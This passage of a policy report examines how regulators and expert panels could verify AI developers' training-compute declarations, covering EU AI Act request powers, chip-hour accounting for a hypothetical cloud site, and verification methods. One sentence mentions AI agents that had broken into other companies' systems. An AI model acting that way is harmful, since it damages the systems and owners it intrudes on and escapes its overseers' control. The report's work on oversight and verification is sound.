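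### Cloud providers

Most of these duties fall on companies that develop models and offer them to others, so they don't apply to a cloud provider that only rents out chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so the EU can ask them about those, but this doesn't make them responsible for the models their customers train.

The EU's request power has the same limit. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". The Commission could not use this power to get invoices from the cloud company that rented the developer its chips. To compare those invoices with the developer's chip-days, it would have to ask the developer for its copies, or write to the cloud company without the power to compel an answer, as a sanctions panel does with a shipping agent.

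If a developer can't estimate its energy use because a compute or hardware provider has withheld critical data, the documentation form lets it write "N/A" and explain what is missing. The developer must still measure or estimate its training compute. The distinction is reasonable because a developer has to know what it ran, but if it rents servers, it may not know how much power the data center used.

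In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by them. A separate rule proposed that year would have required reports from the owners of the largest computing clusters, whether or not they trained models themselves. Neither rule was final when Trump took office. Without them, a cloud provider can know more about a training run than any regulator does and have no duty to report it.

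### What companies publish voluntarily

OpenAI reported in 2020 that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no compute figure. Developers now usually don't disclose training compute for leading closed models, which they offer as a service without releasing the models' inner workings.

Developers of models that anyone can download have often been more open. In 2024, Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and gave enough detail to check the figure. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. The model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵. Meta's figures are therefore consistent with each other,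 but all of them came from Meta.

For closed models, outsiders have to rely on estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, uses the same multiplication if it can find the parameters and tokens. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of training and the share of that speed the developer probably achieved. It estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based partly on unconfirmed reports about the chips. Such estimates are good enough to show how fast compute has grown across the industry, but they are less useful for enforcing a threshold. If the GPT-4 estimate were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could put it above or below the EU's threshold.

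The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. Its December 2025 edition covered 13 companies and found them especially secretive about training data and training compute. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though some of this fall may be due to new questions and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and still compete for customers.

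Other voluntary schemes focus less on compute. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began collecting reports on how AI developers follow the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in the Hiroshima Process. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The questionnaire is mainly about how they manage risk, so a company can complete it without giving a FLOP total. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, surveys companies for its AI Safety Index but also uses public evidence, and it grades companies that don't answer. Like the torture committee's reviews of states without a report, this reduces the advantage of not answering, but only where other evidence exists, and there is little public evidence about the compute of closed models.

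Regulators have had mixed results with informal requests as well. In May 2026, three months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act, OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic had by then held "four to five meetings" with the Commission about its Mythos model without agreeing to give it access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic may not have refused a request, however, since the Commission's spokesman avoided the question when a journalist asked whether it had requested access to Mythos.

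### The EU's first binding requests

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice", and to use its powers where talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

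The Commission sent one set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models, asking how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the other set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. It didn't name the recipients of either set.

None of these accounts mentions a question about compute, but the requests may still have touched on it. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the AI Office expects developers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which requires counting FLOP. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and how hard new models are to monitor. These were sensible priorities after a summer in which AI agents had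 broken into other companies' systems, but they mean that Europe's strongest power to obtain compute figures has not yet been visibly tested.

The copyright requests are a better test of what compulsion adds. Euractiv says their recipients had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions, while Mondaq says both were true. Arab48 reported that in October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says the replies concerned safety and security, but it may have merged the two sets of requests. If these were the copyright recipients, most of a group chosen for its reluctance answered within about seven weeks. That would be impressive, but nobody can calculate a response rate without exact numbers of requests and replies. A formal letter also serves as a reminder, and some companies might have answered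 a second informal one.

The letters had a slightly confusing title, "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may lawfully ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. But these letters concerned general-purpose models, and for those the law says that the provider "shall supply" the information. Mondaq writes that ignoring a request can bring a fine of up to the maximum, while Euractiv describes a second request first and a fine only if the company ignores that too. Under either account, a developer that stays silent risks a fine, a risk shipping companies don't face when they ignore the Libya panel.

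A developer facing a possible fine also has better protection than Al-Kikli, the Libyan commander, who had no comparable way to examine the evidence against him. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full versions if they agree not to pass them on. These rules make it harder for a developer to claim that it can't defend itself without exposing a rival's secrets or its own.

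But developers can give false answers even when they are compelled to respond, and the threat of a fine for misleading information deters them only if someone might detect the lie. In November 2026, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, their letter urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

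### Why companies withhold the figures

OpenAI left the training compute out of its GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Both reasons have some merit, but neither justifies withholding the figure from everyone.

A rival can use a FLOP total to estimate what a model's final training run cost. At the speeds used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run cost about $14 million. The rival could then judge whether its own model was good value or whether a larger one would be worth the money. It wouldn't learn what data the developer used or how it improved its methods, which are harder to copy than a budget. The figure is most sensitive before release and loses much of its value once competitors have built models of the same size.

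The safety argument against disclosure is that details of a powerful model help less careful developers build their own. This was more persuasive in 2023, when few companies had trained anything on the scale of GPT-4. Keeping out thieves and saboteurs is a good reason not to publish where the chips are or how a data centre connects them, but a compute total rounded to two significant figures doesn't help anyone break in.

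A developer can also keep its compute figures from the public and still give them to a regulator. EU officials have to keep the documentation confidential and secure, and signatories to the code have already agreed to provide their compute figures on request. A signatory that then cited secrecy to refuse the AI Office would be in much the same position as Canada, which rejected confidentiality rules it had largely proposed itself. A developer could more reasonably worry about leaks, because an office that held every company's figures would be an attractive target. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect access to models, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder.

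Companies may also have reasons for withholding compute figures that they are less likely to state. A published total can show that a model has passed a legal threshold, or that a developer needed far more compute than a rival to get the same result. A developer that obtained chips in breach of American export controls would probably not want to list them by type. Outsiders can test the stated reasons by asking for less sensitive information, such as the order of magnitude, or the exact figure two years after release. If a company still refused, competition would not explain the refusal well.

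## What a compute-use declaration contains and how it can be checked

To test the compute figures a developer has handed over, a checker has to know how many chips the developer had, how long they ran and what else they could have been doing. Much of that information belongs to the chips' owner, often a cloud provider.

### Two declarations

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organisations declare the large AI computing clusters they own and what they use such clusters for. A company that trains models on its own chips would make both declarations. A large cluster has thousands of high-end AI chips, and a use must be declared if it runs that many chips for several months. These thresholds would exempt most universities and small companies. The paper, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, is about treaties between rival states,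 but a voluntary scheme could use the same two declarations.

| | Ownership declaration | Use declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who files it | The owner of the cluster | The developer or other user |
| Hardware | Location, type and number of chips | Type and number of chips used |
| Time | When chips arrived, left or changed hands | Start, end and total chip-hours |
| Work | Nothing | Kind of work, total FLOP and how the user counted them |
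| Main worry | An enemy could use the list to choose targets | A rival could learn how the user built its model |

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and cloud companies already bill by it. Disclosing where chips are does risk making those sites targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more dangerous.

Baker and colleagues want the use declaration to contain far more, including the training code, the data and the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the finished model). Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, so the developer would load this material only onto secured computers that output little more than a verdict. A body that depends on goodwill would do better to start with the shorter declaration, which is enough for some simple arithmetic.

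### Four questions for a checker

A declaration can mislead in several ways, and Baker and colleagues separate the questions that a checker has to answer.

| Question | An example of the problem |
|---|---|
| Is the declared work described truly? | A developer reports a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that really took 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Does the declared work comply with the rule? | A developer reports a run honestly but skipped a required safety test |
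| Did the declared chips do undeclared work? | The same site trained a second model that nobody reported |
| Are there undeclared chips? | The company left a second building off its list |

Evidence that confirms one claim in a declaration may not help check another. An inspector could repeat part of a training run and prove that the developer described it accurately, but this would not reveal whether the developer was using nearby chips to train something else.

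A verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose an inspector has a 90% chance of catching a false description, a broken rule or undeclared work, but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden building. A company that wants to cheat will use a hidden building, so its risk of getting caught is 20%. It could also split the forbidden work evenly between the hidden building and its declared chips, keeping each part too small to notice. To counter this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the rule's limit, for instance at half of it.

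### A cloud site with 20,000 chips

Suppose a cloud provider declares a site with 20,000 H100 chips. Each can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and at 40% utilization (the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful work) it achieves 4 × 10¹⁴. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so in that time the site can perform

20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The speed is right for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 is about twice as fast, which matches the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second that Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. If every user worked in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, the site's capacity would be about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

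The utilization figure is less certain. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software. They also say that developers commonly reach about 50% in training. A site that ran at 1% for all 90 days would do only 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A checker who assumes 40% is making a fair guess about training, but may be far off for other work.

The site, with 20,000 H100 chips, would draw roughly 28 megawatts at full load. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 700 watts, or 14 megawatts for all of them. But the servers also contain processors, memory and fans, and Nvidia gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts for its own server with eight H100s. The site needs 2,500 of these, which would draw 25.5 megawatts, and cooling and other losses might add a tenth. Actual consumption would usually be somewhat lower, because servers seldom run at their maximum.

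One of the provider's customers declares a single training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a seventh of what the site could have done. Unaccounted capacity is the computing a site could have done in a period minus what its users declared. In this case it is about 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model and enough for five runs at the EU threshold.

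### Innocent explanations for the rest

The customer may have done nothing wrong. It declared its own run, and most of the other chips were probably never available to it. The provider may have rented them to other customers who had no reason to declare anything. Some may have been running finished models for the public, which can take as many chips as training does. Others may have been idle because nobody had rented them or because something had broken. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates from Meta's records for Llama 3, which show 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, 20,000 chips would have nearly ten interruptions a day.

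The site has 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days. An honest provider might account for them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared training run | 6.3 | The customer's declaration and the provider's invoice |
| Other customers | 18.0 | Invoices, with names removed if necessary |
| Running finished models | 12.0 | Logs of requests and answers |
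| Repairs and idle time | 5.0 | Maintenance logs and meter readings |
| Unexplained | 1.9 | Nothing |

A checker doesn't need to explain every chip-hour if the operator can show that too few are left unverified for a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as the central argument of compute accounting. The 1.9 million chip-hours that remain are too few for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 6.9 million at 40% utilization. The limit on unverified time has to allow for a skilled cheat, though, because a developer that used 8-bit numbers could fit the same run into about 3.5 million chip-hours.

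Each line of the account is also only a claim. The 18 million hours for other customers have room for two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps spread over several accounts so that none looks large. An implausible entry is worth a question too. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. For this site, the main questions would be:

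- How many chip-hours did each of the largest customers rent?
- Do any of those customers share an owner or a means of payment?
- How long were chips idle, and do the electricity bills agree?
- Did any group of rented chips exchange data as fast as training requires?

A developer and a checker can also disagree because they counted different things. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that its developer declares as 10²⁵ FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration is honest because it counts only the operations the model required, leaving out the repeats. But a dishonest developer could give the same explanation to hide a second run half as large as the first. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on which operations count, or compare chip-hours instead.

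### Evidence available without the host's consent

Outsiders can gather some evidence about a site without entering it. Baker and colleagues treat most of this evidence as a supplement to stronger checks and give no error ranges for it. The error ranges below are based on simple assumptions and may well be too narrow.

Nvidia knows who first bought its chips, but buyers can resell them or rent them out. Anyone without access to its sales records has to use estimates. Baker and colleagues cite one that put H100 shipments in 2024 at between 1.5 and 2 million, a difference of 500,000 chips, which would fill 25 sites of 20,000 each. Estimates for 2023 include half a million H100s and nearly 4 million data-centre chips of all kinds, so the total also depends on what counts as an AI chip. Such estimates can help to show whether a country's declarations are broadly plausible, but they are too imprecise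 to reveal that 20,000 chips are missing.

A building permit or grid connection gives a better estimate for a single site. A checker who knows only that the site can draw 28 megawatts can estimate how many H100s it holds. Each H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, takes 1.2 to 1.7 kilowatts, which implies about 16,500 to 23,300 chips. At 30% to 50% utilization, they could do 3.8 × 10²⁵ to 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Even the low figure is more than four times the declared run.

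However, permits show what a company is allowed to build or consume, and owners often fill a data centre in stages. If only 5,000 chips had arrived, the site could have done about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the customer would have declared more than half of that. The building may also contain a different chip, or ordinary servers not used for AI.

Satellite images can show when construction finished and whether the cooling equipment is in place. Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery as highly feasible, but doubt that it can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, or that it can always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. A thermal image may also show that the site is giving off heat, which is good evidence against a claim that it stood empty. However, the image covers only the moment when the satellite passes, and weather and the type of cooling affect it.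 Chips also give off heat whether they are training a model or running one for customers.

The evidence is weaker still for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres might work if only those with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. A site with 20,000 chips is well below that, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, but tracking helps much less with the millions already sold.

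Employees may know which customer used the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the public list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, not counting Microsoft's staff, and the list for Google's Gemini has 1,254. Builders, electricians, suppliers and accountants may also know about a hidden site. But a company can divide the work so that few people understand all of it, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number who need to know. A checker would want a document or a second source to support what these people said, as a panel does with its witnesses.

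A monitor can accept such tips without the company's agreement, but protecting the people who send them is harder. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to private interviews of equal length in a building that the inspectors secure. The employer then couldn't tell who had reported something. This is a good idea, but it requires the consent of the company under suspicion.

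Taken together, the remote evidence could support a finding that a known site had far more capacity than its users declared, but it could not show that anyone had trained a second model there.

### Matching the developer with its cloud provider

A cloud provider's records can test a developer's declaration without revealing the model. The developer declares the FLOP, and the provider separately declares the chip-hours it billed. A checker can then calculate the utilization that both figures imply by dividing the FLOP by the chip-hours, by 3,600 seconds and by 10¹⁵. For the declared run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the results might be:

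| Chip-hours billed | Implied utilization | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 125% | The developer also used another provider, or trained with 8-bit numbers |
| 6.5 million | 38% | The two accounts agree |
| 12.5 million | 20% | The run was inefficient, or the developer left out other work of similar size |
| 25 million | 10% | The run was very inefficient, or most of the work is missing from the declaration |

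An impossible figure is useful because the checker can ask the developer for a specific explanation. A low figure is harder to interpret because developers also pay for failed runs, small experiments and time when chips are idle. The checker would have to ask whether the declaration covers only the final run or everything the developer did to produce the model.

Both parties have to give exact numbers. The 6.5 million chip-hours in the second row are about 270,000 chip-days. The EU's form allows that figure to be rounded to 3 × 10⁵, so a party could use nearly 80,000 more chip-days, enough for about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and still declare the same number.

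If a developer and its compute provider report the same compute use, that shows only that their accounts match, as when two governments report the same arms sale. The match is fairly good evidence if they are separate companies with different interests and the provider can produce invoices that match the developer's payments. It is poor evidence if the provider owns part of the developer, and no evidence if they are the same company. Google, for example, can train a model in its own data centre, where there may be no outside customer to bill. If a broker rents the chips and lets them to someone else, the provider's records name the broker instead of the company using them.

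If the provider's and customer's declarations conflict, Baker and colleagues would use the provider's duty to report violations to decide who is at fault. A provider should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than a distant inspector, so if it reports its customer, the customer is probably to blame, and if it says nothing, it may be complicit. This reasoning works for violations a provider can easily see, such as a customer renting 10,000 chips under a false name. It is unfair when the violation is in the computation itself, which customers may encrypt so that the provider cannot read it. A provider's silence, like an airline's failure to answer a panel's letter, is evidence against it only if an innocent party would have known something and reported it.

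### Methods that need the host's consent

Inspectors can find out much more once a host lets them or their equipment in. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, roughly rated how feasible various methods were and how long they would take to prepare.

| Method | What it can show | Feasibility | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | The declared chips are there | High | Under 1 year |
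| Limiting data links between groups of chips | A group is not part of a large training run | High | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power and other readings with a baseline | The chips still do work that an inspector has seen | High | Under 2 years |
| Adding up verified work | Too little chip time is left for a violation | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples of work | A declared run happened as described | Medium | 1–5 years |
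| Adding a secure processor to the chips | What the chips did, or that they could not do forbidden work | Medium | 2–5 years |

These times depend on someone starting the work, so a method that needed a year in 2024 may not be ready now. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no attention. The ratings also depend on one another. Adding up verified work cannot be ready in under a year if the operator has to verify that work by re-running it, because re-running could take five years to be ready, so adding up would have to rely on other methods at first.

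Access can replace some of the missing technology. An inspector allowed to read all the code on a site needs no new equipment to see whether that code trains a model. But few developers would allow this, because the code would reveal their methods to a rival.

#### Limits on data links

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a finished model can answer questions on a few dozen. An operator could therefore limit its ability to train large models by dividing its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to confirm that nobody changes them, without having to see any code.

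In the example, this could show that most of the unaccounted capacity was not used for one large run. The declared run needs about 2,900 chips for the whole 90 days, and the other 17,100 would make about 134 groups. Each group could do at most about 4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilization, far less than 10²⁵. The provider would have to show that its other customers' chips could not have worked together, but it would not have to reveal what those customers were doing.

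Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need one soon. However, its slow links may prevent customers from working with images and video, and new training methods that exchange less data could defeat it. Monitors also cannot use it to check what a site did before it was in place.

#### Power readings

An electricity meter can show whether chips were busy, which helps test a claim that they were idle. It is much less reliable for telling training from other work. Scher and Thiergart note that a determined state could disguise training as something else if it accepted an efficiency loss of perhaps 20%.

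Power and network readings become more useful if an inspector first watches the operator run a known model, checks the code and records a baseline. Later readings that match the baseline suggest that the chips are still doing the same thing. If the readings differ, the inspector asks to see the code again. The operator gives up some privacy only at the start and after each major change.

#### Fingerprints of network traffic

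Cankaya and colleagues propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre without letting the inspector read it. Their equipment would work in four steps:

1. A device on every cable to the outside world computes a hash of the data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but does not reveal what the data was.
2. The inspector receives and stores the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
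3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks that the data produces the same hash, and that the work the operator declared would really have produced that data.

Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and neither has to trust the other's processors. The operator can check that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can check that nobody has changed them.

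An inspector can detect rare false records with a modest number of random checks. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a chance of 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%, while 100 checks give less than 10%. These chances are the same whether the site sent a million records or a trillion.

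Fingerprints would help most with the 12 million chip-hours that the provider says it used to run finished models, because that work sends answers to customers. They wouldn't directly reveal a training run that stayed inside the building. The design is meant to stop the results of such a run from getting out, on the reasonable assumption that a secret model is of limited use to its owner if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building.

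Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team. Parts of the system already exist in financial and military networks. Inspectors would have to make sure that the site has no other connection to the outside, and the operator would have to store the original data for as long as it wanted to be able to prove its case. MIRI's ratings are older than this design and don't cover it.

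#### Re-running samples

During training, developers regularly save the state of the model as a checkpoint. If they keep the checkpoints, code and data, an inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and check whether the result is close to what the developer saved. The match need not be exact, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time.

Repeating a sample of segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose the developer of the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model saved 1,000 equal segments and the inspector repeats ten of them. That takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, or about 26 days on 100 H100s at 40% utilization. If the developer invented a tenth of the segments, the inspector has a 65% chance of finding at least one. Repeating 44 segments raises the chance to 99% but takes more than four times as much compute.

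A developer could join pieces of two real runs, so that only the segment where they meet is false. Ten random checks would miss that segment 99 times out of 100. Baker and colleagues therefore want every segment to undergo tests that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They also want the developer to take its starting values and the order of its data from a random source it cannot control, which makes it much harder to construct a false history afterwards. These tests have had only limited trials, and nobody can rule out a trick that they don't catch.

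Re-running a declared run shows that it took place, but not what the other chips did. A company may prefer to hide a secret model by declaring too much work. It could account for the hours spent on that model by reporting another run twice or by adding calculations it never performed to the declared code. Inspectors would have to look for duplicate runs and useless code as well as undeclared work.

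They would also need a computer that both sides trust, since the developer has to load its weights and code onto it. This is probably the main reason MIRI's paper allows up to five years. Keeping the records is much easier, and the paper suggests that developers could begin within a year. Today's training runs could be checked later only if developers save the checkpoints.

#### Records made by the chips

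The most direct method is to have each chip record its own work. At startup, the chip would load only approved basic software, a feature called secure boot. That software would then sign a certificate for each job, recording the code and data used and the result they produced. The chip would also keep a count of its certificates in memory that the operator cannot change. If the operator handed over 900 certificates and the count was 1,000, the inspector would know that 100 were missing.

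In principle, these records could show that the declared work is real and that the chips did nothing else. They would not reveal chips that the owner never declared. MIRI therefore also discusses chips that report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, which it rates as highly feasible within two to four years.

The weakness is security, because the operator has the chip in its own building and may have a strong motive to tamper with it. Manufacturers already sell chips with some of these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. But Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. A government with billions to spend could presumably mount a stronger attack. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this kind of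 technology, across its own products and those of its competitor AMD.

Owners cannot repair many of these faults after manufacture. Replacing the chips at the example site would cost $600 million, at the price of about $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use. Adding a separate secure processor, in a sealed box around the existing chips, would avoid replacing them. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developing such a processor might take one to two years, and producing and installing it in large numbers another year.

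## How a panel without compulsory powers could examine compute declarations

Over 90 days, the cloud site with 20,000 H100 chips could have done about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the only declared use was one training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A panel of experts could write letters asking about the difference, compare the answers and publish what it found, as the Libya panel does with shipping companies. It could not enter the building or order anyone to explain.

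The published proposals do not set out this procedure. Baker and colleagues leave open which organisation should verify declarations, and Scher and Thiergart mostly consider governments that have already signed an agreement. The declarations and chip-hour accounting used here come from those two papers. The three letters, the timetable, the grades and their limits are inferences from the work of sanctions panels and have not been tested on compute.

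### Three letters

The gap is not suspicious by itself, since almost every cloud site serves customers who have nothing to declare. The panel would do better to send the same questions every quarter to all known sites above a certain size than to write only to sites it distrusts, which would make each letter an accusation. By writing to all of them, the panel would also learn how often ordinary companies reply.

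Suppose the quarter runs from 1 January to 31 March 2027. On 12 April the panel writes separately to the developer, the cloud provider and the host government. The developer and the provider could still coordinate their figures, so the panel asks for documents created before its letters arrived.

| Recipient | Question | Document | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How many FLOP did the run take, and does that include repeated calculations? | Training records | Easy |
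| Developer | How many chip-hours did you pay for, from whom, and did they include failed runs? | Invoices | Medium |
| Provider | How many chips were working at the start and end of the quarter? | Inventory | Easy |
| Provider | How many chip-hours did you bill to this developer? | Invoices | Easy |
| Provider | How many did each of the ten largest other customers use, and do any share an owner or means of payment? | Billing summary, with letters in place of names | Medium |
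| Provider | How much time went on running finished models, on repairs and on nothing? | Request totals, maintenance logs | Medium |
| Government | How much electricity did the site use? | Meter readings | Medium |
| Government | Does any law forbid these companies to answer, and who can waive it? | Text of the law | Easy |

The provider's contract may well forbid it to reveal a customer's bill, so the panel encloses a consent form with its letter to the developer, who can sign the form and send it to the provider.

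Replies to the first letters are due on 10 May. The panel confirms receipt by telephone in the first week and sends a reminder on 3 May. Anyone who has still not answered by the deadline gets one easier question, due on 24 May. The panel keeps a log with one row for each letter, including any reminder and easier question. On 7 June it sends its draft finding, with the arithmetic, to everyone it intends to name. They have three weeks to reply, the minimum the EU gives developers. The panel closes the log on 11 July, 90 days after the first letters, and publishes the next day.

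### Four grades

| Grade | When the panel uses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Documents from at least two parties agree, and the time left over is too short for a large run | Whether the documents are honest |
| Unexplained | Too much time has no support, but no evidence conflicts with the account | Whether anyone hid a model |
| Contradicted | Independent evidence conflicts with a specific statement, and its author has had a chance to explain | Whether the false statement was deliberate |
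| No reply | The recipient got the letter and the reminder but did not answer | How anyone used the chips |

The panel sets its limit for unsupported chip-hours at about 1.7 million. It chose half of what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs in 8-bit numbers because a cheat could split the run between two sites.

The panel grades the developer's run separately from the rest of the site. A developer may have described its own run perfectly and not know what the other 17,000 chips were doing. A single grade for the site would penalize the developer for what the provider did not disclose.

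The panel should call a declaration "contradicted" only if ordinary inefficiency cannot explain the conflict. Suppose the provider says it had installed only 5,000 chips, but the grid operator's meter shows an average load of 24 megawatts. Even at 1.7 kilowatts each, 5,000 H100s would draw only 8.5 megawatts, so the building contains more chips or something else that uses a lot of power, and the provider should be able to say which. If the developer's figures merely implied low utilization, the panel would call the run "unexplained".

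### A full reply

In the first outcome, everyone answers. The developer and the provider both report 6.3 million chip-hours for the declared run. Of the site's 43.2 million chip-hours, the provider leaves 1.9 million unaccounted for, slightly above the limit. When the panel asks again, the provider traces 600,000 of these to tests of new servers, leaving 1.3 million unaccounted for.

The provider attributes 18 million chip-hours to other customers. The largest of them used 1.6 million, so no single customer had much room for an undeclared run. No two of the top ten share an owner or a means of payment. If two of them had used 1.6 million and 1.5 million and paid from the same account, the panel would have asked the provider to forward a letter to them.

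The government's meter readings come to 52,000 megawatt-hours, against about 60,500 if the whole site had run at full load. This fits the provider's claim that roughly an eighth of the chip time was spent idle or under repair, but it does not show what the busy chips were doing. The 12 million chip-hours declared for running finished models are the least well supported part of the account, because they would be enough for three training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP using 8-bit numbers. The panel can compare the provider's request total with what customers paid for, but a determined provider could falsify both.

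The panel may grade the declared run and the rest of the site as consistent. It may say that the records agree and that, if the figure for finished models is right, no known customer had enough time for a large undeclared run, but it may not conclude that nobody trained another model.

### A partial reply that cites trade secrets

In the second outcome, the developer answers in full. The provider confirms the number of chips and the developer's bill but calls everything else a trade secret. The declared run is still consistent. But nothing supports the developer's account of the other 36.9 million chip-hours, which would be enough for ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each at 8-bit precision, so the panel has to grade them as unexplained.

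Before it publishes that grade, the panel should offer the provider some ways to answer without giving away its customers:

1. The provider says yes or no: did any customer, or any group of customers with a common owner, use more than 1.7 million chip-hours without declaring a run?
2. Two members of the panel read the billing summary and put the details in a confidential annex.
3. An outside auditor reads the invoices and gives the panel only the answer to the yes-or-no question.

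The first offer is easiest for the provider, but the panel would have only the provider's word. The annex gives the panel real evidence, though readers have to trust the panel's summary of it. With an auditor, neither the panel nor its readers see the invoices. If the auditor finds no such customer, the panel can grade the rented chips as consistent and say that it relied on the auditor. The panel would still need evidence for the time spent on finished models.

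A recent agreement between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, contains terms that a panel could borrow. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition, under which Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Under similar terms, a cloud provider could black out its customers' names, but it could not stop the panel from saying which findings the missing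 names had weakened.

If the provider turns down all three offers, the panel still cannot conclude that somebody trained a hidden model. But it can report that the provider refused to answer a yes-or-no question. Trade secrecy does not explain that refusal well, since the answer would not have named any customer.

### Silence

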